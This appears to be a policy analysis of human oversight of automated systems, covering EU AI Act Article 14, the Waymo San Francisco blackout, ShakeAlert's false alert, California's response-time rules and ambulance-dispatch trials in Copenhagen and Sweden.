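In its 2020 guidance, the UK Information Commissioner's Office asked for meaningful human involvement and warned that a decision can still count as solely automated if a person merely rubber-stamps it. Washington State requires meaningful human review of high-impact government decisions that involve facial recognition. Both concern what the person contributes to a decision. Article 14 instead covers what the system enables the person to do, so an ambulance service could buy software that fully complies with it and still have dispatchers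 who approve all the software's rankings without reading them.

EU data protection law contains a test closer to the British one. In its SCHUFA judgment on credit scores, the Court of Justice held that a decision can count as automated if it depends decisively on the machine's result, even where an employee has the formal power to decide. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that complying with Articles 14 and 26 doesn't determine whether a decision counts as automated under data protection law. A service whose dispatchers almost always follow the ranking needs separate legal advice on this.

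Green found that none of the seven documents that call for meaningful involvement defines it. They suggest that supervisors must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and weigh all the relevant information, but most of the research Green reviews shows people doing these things badly. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and so detained more people. But in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

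Green argues that if supervisors can't catch the errors, requiring supervision makes matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can promote an algorithm as better than human judgement, then answer criticism by pointing to the human who checks it. When something goes wrong, that human takes the blame. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. An ambulance service could likewise blame a dispatcher who accepted a wrong rank.

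Green would require agencies to justify in writing any use of an algorithm in high-stakes decisions and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. They could start using the algorithm only after public review and approval.

Defenders of Article 14 can answer that a legal duty strengthens the supervisor's position. Dispatchers who oversee a high-risk system must have the authority to do so, and a service that disciplines them for reasonable overrides would struggle to show that they have it. The duty also gives the authorities a standard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider must do more than warn supervisors about bias, because Article 14 requires effective oversight, and a breach can lead to a substantial fine. The Act also doesn't rely on oversight alone, since its accuracy requirement applies regardless of how many people supervise the system.

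This answer is convincing only if somebody checks. An inspector who accepts an organisational chart as proof will create the false sense of security that Green describes. Green's evidence comes largely from courts, policing and experiments, so it doesn't show how well dispatchers or traffic operators would do. But it is strong enough to put the burden of proof on whoever claims that the supervision works. Articles 14 and 26 do not require a deployer to publish such proof before launch. A city or ambulance service could publish it voluntarily, and would then have evidence to show after the first serious mistake.

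### The European standard

An agreed technical standard would make it easier for inspectors to check whether oversight is effective, but the European one, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to speed up this and related work, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The German edition of the draft came out in August 2026, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 7 October as the end of the public enquiry.

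The final text will have legal effect only after the European Commission reviews the standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of compliance will then apply, and an authority that disagrees will have to prove its case, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

The draft's table of contents, which DIN has published, is more specific than Article 14. It covers reaction times, overload and cases in which a person cannot technically intervene in real time. It divides oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring. It also lists limits on the residual risk in measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, which could help the operator with two tunnels to watch. Testing for automation bias has a separate heading from awareness of it. If the testing clause survives the enquiry in a strong form, it will answer part of Laux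 and Ruschemeier's objection.

The standard will be less useful to deployers than to providers. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as a standard for all sectors, intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It therefore probably won't specify how many operators a road authority's control room needs. International guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, was also still in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government.

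### Spain's advice

Spain's AESIA published its guide in December 2025 to help organisations while the standards are unfinished. It isn't binding, and AESIA plans to update it. The guide still refers readers to prEN 18229-1 for human oversight, but that draft now covers only logging.

The guide's most useful proposal is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether supervisors notice. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it in tests before launch and later in training. In AESIA's example, an insulin pump system proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor must spot the mistake, mark it and enter the right dose. A dispatch centre could run a similar test by having the software rank a recorded call from a stroke patient as minor. AESIA would allow the mode only in test environments, because someone could act on a deliberate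 error in live operation.

AESIA also recommends recording both what the system proposed or did and what the person finally did. An ambulance service could use these records to find dispatchers who never disagree with the software, and an expert witness would need the records to give any opinion on bias.

For high-risk systems, AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop. It is wary of a human on the loop, which it describes as correcting the system's actions afterwards, because some harm is hard to reverse. This is sound advice for call ranking, where a dispatcher already handles each call, but it doesn't suit traffic signals. In the guide's two worked examples, the insulin pump and a system for granting welfare payments, a professional has time to consider each case.

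AESIA acknowledges that approving every action is often impossible when there are very many. A Spanish city with an AI signal controller is in that position, so it will have to depart from the usual recommendation. It should record why nobody approves individual signal changes and what protects pedestrians until an operator notices a fault and acts on it.

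## Choosing what a person decides, and how many people that takes

A city can work out before buying a signal controller whether operators would have time to correct its faults. It has to compare the time an operator needs with the time available, and the number of cases that need an operator with the number on shift. If there is too little time or too few operators, they can't reliably prevent harm, however well trained they are. Having enough of both doesn't prove that they will decide well.

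### The time-budget test

The time budget runs from the first sign of a fault to the last moment at which intervention still helps. Within that time a supervisor has to notice the sign, understand it, decide what to do and act, and the system has to carry out the command. Supervision can work only if

notice + understand + decide + act + system delay ≤ time budget.

The figures in this table are illustrative, and a real service would have to measure its own.

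| Decision | Time budget | Notice | Understand and decide | Act, plus system delay | Total | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake alert | 10 seconds | 3 seconds | 30 seconds | 5 seconds | 38 seconds | No |
| Single signal change | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 4 seconds | 3 seconds | 9 seconds | No |
| Ambulance assignment | 2 minutes | 10 seconds | 35 seconds | 15 seconds | 1 minute | Yes |
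| Evacuation order | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 25 minutes | 10 minutes | 40 minutes | Yes |

A single signal change fails the test, but a faulty timing plan that the controller repeats all day gives an operator much more time to act. An operator who corrects the plan after ten minutes still protects everyone who crosses later. The authority should therefore apply the test to each kind of fault separately.

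For an evacuation, the time available to decide has to be worked out backwards from when the hazard will arrive. If a wildfire will reach a village in three hours and the residents need two hours to leave, the commander has one hour to decide. If a blocked road adds half an hour to the drive out, the commander has only half an hour.

Average times are misleading here. If nine dispatchers in ten can correct an ambulance assignment within a minute but the tenth takes three, the average is well within the two-minute limit, yet one in ten of the patients affected still gets the wrong ambulance. A service should time its staff at the end of a night shift, with other work on their screens, and plan for the slow results. The system's own delay is often the easiest part to shorten, since an engineer can change it once for everybody.

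### An alert that nobody could check in time

An earthquake early warning system detects shaking near the source and alerts people farther away before it reaches them. They may get only a few seconds' notice, and having a person check the alert before it goes out would use up most or all of that time.

On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates, warned people of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. According to USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), the software had misinterpreted data from five seismometers near the border with California. Three gave false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres, a fourth had malfunctioned, and the fifth had picked up local noise in a built-up area.

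ShakeAlert needs data from at least four sensors, about 20 kilometres apart, before it sends an alert, according to Fox 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025). That rule protects well against one bad sensor but less well against a fault that several sensors share, because the software can then treat one communications problem as agreement among three stations.

People reviewed the alert only after it had gone out. Staff on watch around the clock checked the data and concluded that the alert was false, and the agency removed the earthquake from its web pages. Recalling a warning that has already reached people's phones is harder. If staff had to approve every alert before it went out, they would probably have stopped this one, but they would also delay the genuine ones.

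ShakeAlert's record so far supports putting speed first. Robert de Groot, who leads its operations team, told KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, that this was the first completely false alert to result from something in the field. Earlier mistakes had sent warnings of real earthquakes to too many people. USGS is changing how the software handles false triggers but still requires extremely rapid alerts. People exercise their judgement beforehand, when they decide how much evidence the software needs to send an alert, which is consistent with Bainbridge's advice on processes that fail within seconds.

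### Approval, veto or later review

If a person can intervene in time, the service still has to decide whether the system should wait for them. The service can require approval, let the system act unless somebody vetoes the action, or let it act and have a person review the results later.

Requiring human approval suits evacuation orders because a false order puts thousands of people on the road, nobody can fully undo it, and there is usually time for a check. However, approval delays correct proposals as much as wrong ones. The service also needs a deputy with the same authority, and a rule about when the deputy takes over, in case the person who must approve is asleep or on another call.

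A veto suits many ambulance assignments, because a crew can set off at once and change direction a minute later. Suppose software makes 100 assignments and a dispatcher takes 15 seconds to approve each one. Approval then adds 25 minutes to patients' total waiting time. If two assignments are wrong, each mistake delays a patient by ten minutes, and the dispatcher catches one, approval prevents only ten minutes of delay. When the dispatcher catches half the mistakes, approval saves time overall only if more than five assignments in 100 are wrong.

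With a veto, the dispatcher checks while the ambulance is already moving. Catching the same mistake a minute later saves nine minutes instead of ten, and the check delays nobody else. The dispatcher may well catch fewer mistakes, since the dispatch goes ahead unless they object and their attention can lapse, but patients would be better off than under approval even if the dispatcher caught only half as many. These figures treat all minutes as equal, but fifteen seconds can matter much more in a cardiac arrest than for a sprained ankle, so a service should repeat the calculation for each level of urgency.

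Later review suits decisions that are too fast or too numerous for anyone to check individually, such as signal changes and earthquake alerts. It doesn't delay the decisions, and it can reveal patterns that a single case would not show. But it can't protect the first people a fault affects, so they need an automatic safeguard, such as the device that prevents conflicting green lights. The interval between reviews also matters, because a junction with a 90-second signal cycle runs through 40 cycles an hour, and a daily review could let a fault that shortens the pedestrian phase repeat 960 times.

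A single system can combine these arrangements. Ambulance software might send a crew to a suspected cardiac arrest automatically, subject to a veto, but need a dispatcher's approval before it refuses a caller an ambulance. A crew sent unnecessarily can turn round, although it is unavailable to others in the meantime, whereas a caller wrongly refused an ambulance may not ring back. AESIA's preference for a human in the loop makes most sense for such refusals.

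### The capacity test

Every approval takes up somebody's time. Suppose a control room has *c* supervisors who each handle *m* requests a minute, and *r* requests arrive each minute. The share of capacity in use is

r / (cm).

If this is more than 1, the backlog grows by *r* − *cm* requests a minute.

A team of 20 people who each handle one request a minute is busy 60% of the time when 12 requests arrive a minute. At 40 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute and reaches 600 after half an hour. A request that arrives then waits 30 minutes if staff take requests in order. Even if the rate immediately drops back to 12, the backlog shrinks by only eight a minute and takes 75 minutes to clear.

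Staff need spare capacity even below that limit, because requests don't arrive evenly. Under the usual assumptions of queueing theory (random arrivals and handling times that vary around the average), only about one request in 40 has to wait when 12 arrive a minute. A rate of 19 a minute is still just within the limit, but three requests in four would wait, and the average delay over all requests would be about 45 seconds.

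Waiting time counts toward the time limit. If staff must answer a request within two minutes and handling it takes one, the request can wait at most one minute. At 40 requests a minute, the wait reaches that limit after one minute. From then on, the 20 people answer every new request too late, even though they are all working as fast as before.

Staff could keep pace with 40 requests a minute if each person finished one every 30 seconds. But if a proper check takes a minute, they would have to skip part of it, and supervision would get worse even though requests were not piling up. A manager should therefore calculate *m* from the time a proper check takes, not from the fastest rate staff have ever managed.

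The greatest danger is a single event that produces many requests at once. A few dozen people can look after thousands of machines, but not if all the machines need help on the same evening.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, however, a car first sends a request over the network for a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer.

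In a filing with the state's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) describes how this arrangement failed. Some signals were out as early as noon, but the cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests began to rise far above normal and answers slowed, leaving some cars stopped at dark junctions. At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was keeping a fire truck from an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). About nine minutes later, Waymo suspended service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot.

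Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the state's definition of needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

A summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both describe a city hearing on 2 March 2026. They report these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice as many cars as Waymo had in the area.

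The consequences were serious even with the lower number of cars. SFCTA lists at least three cases in which cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, and the city's first responders did this in at least two cases.

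City staff also struggled to reach the company. Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs the city's Department of Emergency Management, testified that they called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, The Voice of San Francisco reports. They once spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from the cars had delayed answers on the hotline too. An emergency line needs its own staff, because the same events that increase requests from the cars also lead firefighters to call.

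### What went wrong, according to Waymo and its critics

The cars had mostly managed the dark signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 on 20 December, and explains that Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early deployment. The requests had worked during smaller power cuts, but this time they created a backlog, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for permission to make a manoeuvre that Waymo had designed them to make alone.

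Under the capacity test, Waymo could hire more assistants (raising *c*), help them answer faster (raising *m*) or have the cars send fewer requests (lowering *r*). It has concentrated on the last. It can now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dead signals spike. At the hearing, the company said it had also trained more people for the hotline and set up a way to handle the most urgent problems first.

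Lowering *r* is probably the right approach, because no company will keep enough assistants on shift for a citywide blackout. But people then check fewer crossings when the streets are most chaotic. Whether that is safe depends on how often the assistants refused requests before the change. If they confirmed almost every request, their checks added little except delay. If they refused one in 20, some of the 7,000 crossings may have been safe only because an assistant stopped the car first. Waymo has not published the refusal rate, and a regulator should ask for it before accepting the change.

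The alert is useful, but it may come late. In the example with 20 people, answers are too slow one minute after the surge begins. Dark signals across a whole district are an earlier sign. On 20 December the first ones appeared about five hours before the requests surged, early enough for Waymo to send most of the fleet home. The case for doing so is clearer in hindsight, because the cars were coping until late afternoon and people without power still needed transport. Waymo could have decided in advance how many signals had to be dark before it reduced the number of cars on the road.

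The number of assistants remains in dispute. SFCTA notes that Waymo's representatives would not disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars at the hearing, nor how long cars had obstructed traffic. KQED, however, reports that the company says it employs 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. If all 70 were on shift and each handled one request a minute, they could keep up with one request from every car every 43 minutes. But if 500 cars in one city each sent a request every five minutes, that city alone would produce 100 requests a minute, and the backlog would grow by at least 30 a minute.

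Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told the hearing that the company analyses demand closely and can add assistants to match it. That works for predictable demand, such as a busy Saturday night. In a sudden blackout, the extra people have to log in and get up to date before they can help. City legislators were troubled that some of the operators work in the Philippines, though Jain said this had made no difference. For the capacity test, the distance matters only if it lengthens the delay or means assistants know less about local conditions.

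More staff would not have solved everything. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, which could stop a car's request from reaching an assistant. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford University, noticed in pictures from that evening that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who handles each car separately may give the right answer to a car that can't act on it because other cars are in the way. Somebody has to see the whole jam and decide which car moves first.

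Waymo told the Public Utilities Commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's current rulemaking. That is hard to accept after a 40-minute ambulance delay. Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing, thought the company's support was adequate for daily operations but not for a disaster. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who specialises in autonomous vehicles, wants regulators to demand proof that a fleet could cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). An earthquake would be harder to handle than the blackout because it could damage roads and networks at the same time, and far more emergency vehicles could need clear streets.

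### Other stoppages in 2026

On the night of 31 March, more than 100 driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in Wuhan at about the same time. Some passengers stayed inside for up to 90 minutes because they couldn't open the doors or were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, according to Spooky (2026), in *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously*. The article gives no confirmed cause, so it is unclear whether a shortage of remote staff contributed. Still, 100 simultaneous breakdowns would strain almost any team. Answering a car's request for help may take a minute, but getting a frightened passenger out of a traffic lane takes much longer, so *m* falls while *r* rises.

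*Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July holiday. Remote assistants can't recharge a car, so clearing breakdowns like these depends on how many recovery crews and tow trucks can get through the crowds. A company should apply the capacity test to those crews and trucks as well.

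In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo says that nobody was hurt and no car crashed at the construction site. It later recalled its robotaxis to update how their software handles closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

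More assistants might not have helped on the freeways, because a car won't request help if its software mistakes a closed lane for an open one. A short queue of requests can therefore mean either that the cars need little help or that they often fail to detect when they need it. To find out which, a company has to look at cases where its cars didn't request help.

### California's response-time rules

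California approved new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. They also implement a 2024 state law, AB 1777, which was already due to take effect when the hearing took place. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Title 13, Division 1, Chapter 1, Article 3.8* sets out what companies must certify from 1 July 2026 for lighter vehicles that drive without a human driver, such as robotaxis:

- Remote staff answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds whenever a vehicle is on a public road.
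- Officials standing near a vehicle can reach remote staff within 30 seconds through a two-way voice device.
- Remote staff can immobilise the vehicle, move it as an official directs or let the official move it.
- Within two minutes of an electronic message from an emergency official, the company directs its fleet to leave or avoid the area that the message marks.

The staff who answer must also know the vehicle's situation, so a call centre that only takes messages wouldn't comply. Bilal Mahmood, the city legislator who called the hearing, described a "massive" gap between 30 seconds and the roughly 50 minutes the city had experienced.

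The two-minute limit covers only the company's instruction to its cars. Suppose a fire commander takes a minute to mark the area, the company uses its full two minutes, and the cars need another four to drive out. The street is clear after seven minutes, so a fire engine three minutes away has to stop behind the cars. In gridlock like that of 20 December, the cars may not get out at all. Commanders should send the message as soon as they know the address, and firefighters still need to be able to move a car themselves. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the San Francisco Fire Department, told the hearing that remote operators sometimes can't move the cars.

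Area closures could still prevent a lot of trouble, because they keep more cars from arriving. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that a company may have its permit restricted or suspended if its cars violate a closure. At the March hearing, Waymo would not commit to connecting its software to the city's own notices to avoid an area. Under the new rules, a city that wants to send closure messages can notify the company, which then has 30 business days to provide the necessary information, so a city that waits for the next blackout to give notice will be too late.

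The rules are weaker on the problem that started the trouble in December. A separate part of the California DMV's regulations requires companies to describe how they assign remote assistance requests and how they decide how many assistants must be available. Assistants need a driving licence and training for each type of request they handle. But the provision sets no ratio of assistants to cars and no time limit for answering a car's own request. A company could therefore answer every fire department call within 30 seconds while its cars waited half an hour at dark junctions.

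A fixed ratio, such as one assistant for every 20 cars, could be wasteful for a fleet that rarely needs help and far too low in a blackout. A limit on waiting time is better because it leaves the company free to hire people, improve the software or run fewer cars. The DMV can already reduce a company's fleet in a particular area if it finds a problem, which lowers *r* directly. Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act don't set response times either, so a European authority would have to write its own into a permit or contract.

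A regulator can still learn a lot from the description California requires, as long as it asks which value of *r* the company used. A figure based on an ordinary Saturday is a poor guide to a night when every traffic light in the city is out. The company should also have to state what its cars do if nobody answers, and how many seconds they wait before doing it.

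## Evidence from ambulance dispatch, where the system advises and a person decides

A dispatcher with plenty of time can still follow bad advice or ignore good advice. The review by Lee and colleagues includes only two randomised trials of how advice from software changes dispatchers' decisions, one Danish and one Swedish. In both, a person made the final decision, and staff would have scored higher on each trial's main measure if they had always followed the advice.

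### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

If a dispatcher recognises over the phone that a patient's heart has stopped, the caller can start chest compressions before the ambulance arrives. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether software could help dispatchers in Copenhagen recognise more of these cases. The software analysed calls live and updated its estimate of the probability of cardiac arrest every second. When the estimate passed a threshold, a program chose at random whether to show a prominent alert on the dispatcher's screen or record the alert without showing it.

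The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore an alert. If they accepted it, their instructions were to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately.

Dispatchers who saw the alerts recognised 93.1% of confirmed arrests (296 of 318), compared with 90.5% (304 of 336) for those who didn't. If the alerts had no effect, a difference this large would still turn up in about 15 of 100 such trials (p = 0.15). The alerts also didn't speed up recognition, which took about 1.7 minutes on average in both groups, even though the software had typically raised its alert 20 seconds earlier.

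The trial was too small to show that the alerts were useless. A rough calculation from the totals suggests that their effect on recognition could plausibly be anywhere from 2 points worse to 7 points better. Blomberg and colleagues had planned for a 10-point improvement because an earlier study had found a gap of that size between the software and dispatchers. But dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests in the trial, so even a perfect score would have added only 9.5 points. The trial would have needed about 1,700 confirmed arrests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2.6-point effect, which would have taken roughly seven years at Copenhagen's rate.

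Only calls with an alert entered the trial, so it can't show what happens when the software misses an arrest, as it did in 15% of cases. Dispatchers are unlikely to catch those arrests themselves. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, notes that dispatchers and the software missed the same patients, though the software missed fewer. Lee and colleagues cite a later study of an alert system in use, in which misses often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, callers who reported normal breathing, and language barriers, all of which can mislead a person too.

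### Why the alerts were hard to trust

The share of a system's alerts that are correct is its positive predictive value. It depends on how rare the condition is as well as on how good the software is. In Copenhagen, the software processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 were cardiac arrests that ambulance crews had not witnessed themselves. It detected 85.0% of the arrests (its sensitivity) and raised no alert in 97.4% of the other calls (its specificity). From these figures:

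- correct alerts: 0.850 × 1,110 ≈ 944
- false alerts: 0.026 × 167,939 ≈ 4,366
- positive predictive value: 944 / (944 + 4,366) ≈ 17.8%

More than four in five alerts were therefore wrong, despite a specificity of 97.4%, because other calls outnumbered arrests by about 151 to 1. Detecting every arrest would have raised the predictive value only to about 20%. For half the alerts to be correct, the software would have had to wrongly flag under 0.6% of the other calls, instead of 2.6%. Dispatchers mistook about 0.4% of the other calls for arrests, which gave them a predictive value of 55.8%, but they recognised only 77.5% of all arrests, including those without an alert.

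Software has improved a great deal since the trial began in 2018. In UC San Diego's small comparison, a newer system gave better resuscitation instructions than dispatchers. A newer alert system could well have a higher specificity, but a buyer should still repeat this calculation with the number of cardiac arrests in its own calls.

An alert is useful only if it changes what the dispatcher does, and the Copenhagen alerts were even less reliable in the cases where they could have done so. Across both groups, the software detected 54 arrests that dispatchers failed to recognise, but it also raised 1,519 false alerts on calls to which dispatchers had sent less than the full cardiac arrest response. An alert that contradicted the dispatcher was therefore correct about once in 29 times (54 of 1,573). This figure is approximate, because a dispatcher can send the full response without recognising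 an arrest, but it makes the dispatchers' hesitation look more reasonable.

Hesitating to follow an alert can be reasonable and still be the wrong policy. Following every alert would have meant about 28 extra emergency responses for each additional cardiac arrest recognised, and 2.7% more ambulances sent with lights and sirens overall. A service with ambulances to spare might accept that increase, since every minute matters in a cardiac arrest, but one that regularly runs out might not. Managers should make that choice in advance, because a dispatcher can't assess the whole city's ambulance supply during an emergency call.

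They could also require less of the dispatcher. If an alert only required the dispatcher to have the caller check the patient's breathing again, a false alert would waste a few seconds instead of an ambulance journey. The same reasoning applies to other rare emergencies. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (Wilson, Roach and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-person team in Wales that monitors a list of nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day and sends specialist crews to about 15 incidents. Software as accurate as Copenhagen's would flag about 64 of those calls, 13 of them correctly. These flags would be a poor basis for sending a helicopter, but a useful way to choose which calls a clinician should look at first. From observing the team, Wilson and colleagues found that unobtrusive assistance was most promising at the first of its three decision steps.

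Hildt says that nobody has studied why the Copenhagen dispatchers ignored alerts, but considers poor communication, too little training and a lack of trust plausible reasons. The alerts also came without explanations. Blomberg and colleagues say that in hindsight they should have given dispatchers more education.

The dispatchers may have learned from experience to distrust the system. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* recounts a finding by Dietvorst and colleagues that people trust an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake, even when it clearly outperforms humans. In Copenhagen, the whole dispatch centre saw about five alerts a day, and about one was correct, so many dispatchers must have seen several false alerts before their first correct one.

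### Choosing between waiting patients in Sweden

The Swedish trial, called MADLAD, tested advice that dispatchers asked for. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied situations in which at least two adults were waiting when an ambulance became free. A nurse had already decided that each needed only a low-priority response. The dispatcher selected the patients on the screen and pressed a button. In about half of the situations, chosen at random, the software marked the patient with the highest risk score, calculated from the nurse's notes and the answers to standard questions. The dispatcher conferred with the nurses and chose who would get the ambulance.

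The researchers counted the choice as correct if that patient turned out to have the highest National Early Warning Score, a measure of severity based on vital signs such as pulse and temperature. Ambulance crews measured these on arrival. If the scores were equal, either choice counted as correct.

The trial ran for almost four years, and its analysis covered 1,245 situations. Staff chose correctly in 68.3% of them with advice and in 62.5% without it. Random choice would have been correct in 55.7%. Staff without advice beat that by only 6.8 percentage points, and the advice nearly doubled the margin. With advice, staff made one more correct choice in about every 17 situations.

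Staff with advice also decided faster. The median time between pressing the button and sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with advice and 202 without, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. The advice may have helped staff settle close cases that they would otherwise have discussed at length, or it may have led them to think less.

The evidence for the improvement is fragile. Its p-value, 0.047, is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and Spangler and colleagues report that changing the random numbers used to estimate missing measurements can push the result over it. They stopped the trial before reaching the planned 1,500 situations because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. Lee and colleagues rate the trial's risk of bias as high, compared with "some concerns" for the Copenhagen trial.

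Some dispatchers also seem to have pressed the button again when they got no advice the first time. This weakens the trial but suggests that they wanted the advice. They had more reason to trust their software than the dispatchers in Copenhagen had to trust theirs, because its choice was correct in 72.2% of situations. It also only had to choose between two waiting patients, rather than find one rare case among 150 others.

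### What the overrides were worth

Staff followed the advice in 80.9% of situations. In the group without advice, staff chose the same patient as the software in only 54.0%, so the advice changed their decisions. If staff had always followed the advice, 72.2% of their choices would have been correct instead of 68.3%.

Overrides therefore cost 3.9 points overall. Since staff overrode the advice in 19.1% of situations, the average cost of an override was

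3.9 / 19.1 ≈ 0.20,

or about 20 percentage points. In 100 overridden situations, following the software would have sent the ambulance to the sicker patient about 20 more times.

This result doesn't mean that ambulance services should abolish overrides. The researchers decided to make the comparison only after the trial, and it rests on about 126 overrides. All the patients were low priority, so the result may not hold for urgent calls. The comparison also depends on a single severity score. A patient in severe pain can score lower than one with a fever, and a dispatcher may have good reason to send the first ambulance to the patient in pain. Patients who waited longer also had their vital signs measured later, when their condition might have changed.

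The trial also left out many of the situations in which a human override makes most sense. Dispatchers had to exclude cases in which the choice depended on distance or on conditions at the scene, such as a patient lying outdoors in the cold. In everyday service, a dispatcher who knows about such conditions should override software that doesn't account for them, and these overrides could be worth far more than those in the trial.

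*Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026) found that dispatchers used an automatic ambulance assignment system less when events were more complex, though designers often introduce such systems to help with complex events. Assigning ambulances manually is sensible if the dispatcher has information that the system lacks, but a mistake if the dispatcher does it because they are overloaded. To tell which is happening, a service has to compare the results of automatic and manual assignment for events of similar complexity.

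### Why showing confidence changed so little

The Swedish display showed advice in red when the software's confidence was high and in orange when it was low. The software's choice was correct in 78.5% of red cases and 67.4% of orange ones, but staff followed the advice almost equally often, in 81.7% of red cases and 80.3% of orange ones.

The trial did not establish why. One likely reason is that dispatchers had little chance to learn how informative the colours were. Advice appeared only about 21 times a month across all the dispatchers in the trial, too few for them to notice an 11-point difference unless somebody told them what the ambulance crews had measured. The design may also have contributed, since red and orange are both warning colours and neither came with an instruction to do anything differently.

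Requiring staff to follow red advice might work better than only marking it with a colour. Spangler and colleagues calculated that staff would have been right in 71.8% of situations if they had always followed red advice and kept their own decisions in the orange cases. That is almost as often as if they had followed all the advice. Overriding red advice thus accounted for about nine-tenths of the loss in accuracy from overrides (3.5 of 3.9 percentage points).

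A service could therefore let the dispatcher decide alone on orange advice, but require a second nurse to agree before anyone overrides red advice. This would also discourage some correct overrides, but only where the software is most often right. This calculation was also made after the trial, so the rule would need its own trial.

### When the advice is wrong

Neither trial gave dispatchers wrong advice on purpose, and no published experiment appears to have done so by early December 2026. But the MADLAD totals allow a rough estimate of how staff responded to the software's mistakes. Suppose that every situation involved two patients and that only one was the right choice. In 1,000 situations, the software would be right in 722 and wrong in 278. Let *x* be the number of times staff followed correct advice and *y* the number of times they overrode wrong advice. Staff chose correctly 683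 times and followed the advice 809 times, so

*x* + *y* = 683 and *x* + (278 − *y*) = 809.

The solution is *x* = 607 and *y* = 76.

| In 1,000 situations | Staff followed the advice | Staff overrode it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice was right | 607 | 115 | 722 |
| Advice was wrong | 202 | 76 | 278 |
| Total | 809 | 191 | 1,000 |

By this estimate, staff caught only 27% of the software's mistakes. About 40% of their overrides were right, but more than half would have had to be right for overriding to improve the results.

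If the software was equally accurate in the group without advice, the same calculation suggests that unaided staff chose the sicker patient in about 65% of the situations that the software got wrong. Seeing the wrong advice would then have lowered the success rate from 65% to 27%. Allowing for patients with equal scores lowers these figures to perhaps 50% and 20%, which is still a large drop.

The modest overall benefit may therefore be the net result of two much larger effects. In 1,000 situations, the advice would have added about 164 correct choices where the software was right and removed about 106 where it was wrong. These are estimates from published totals, and Spangler and colleagues could check them against the individual cases. A service that measured only the average improvement would miss that its staff had become worse at catching the software's mistakes.

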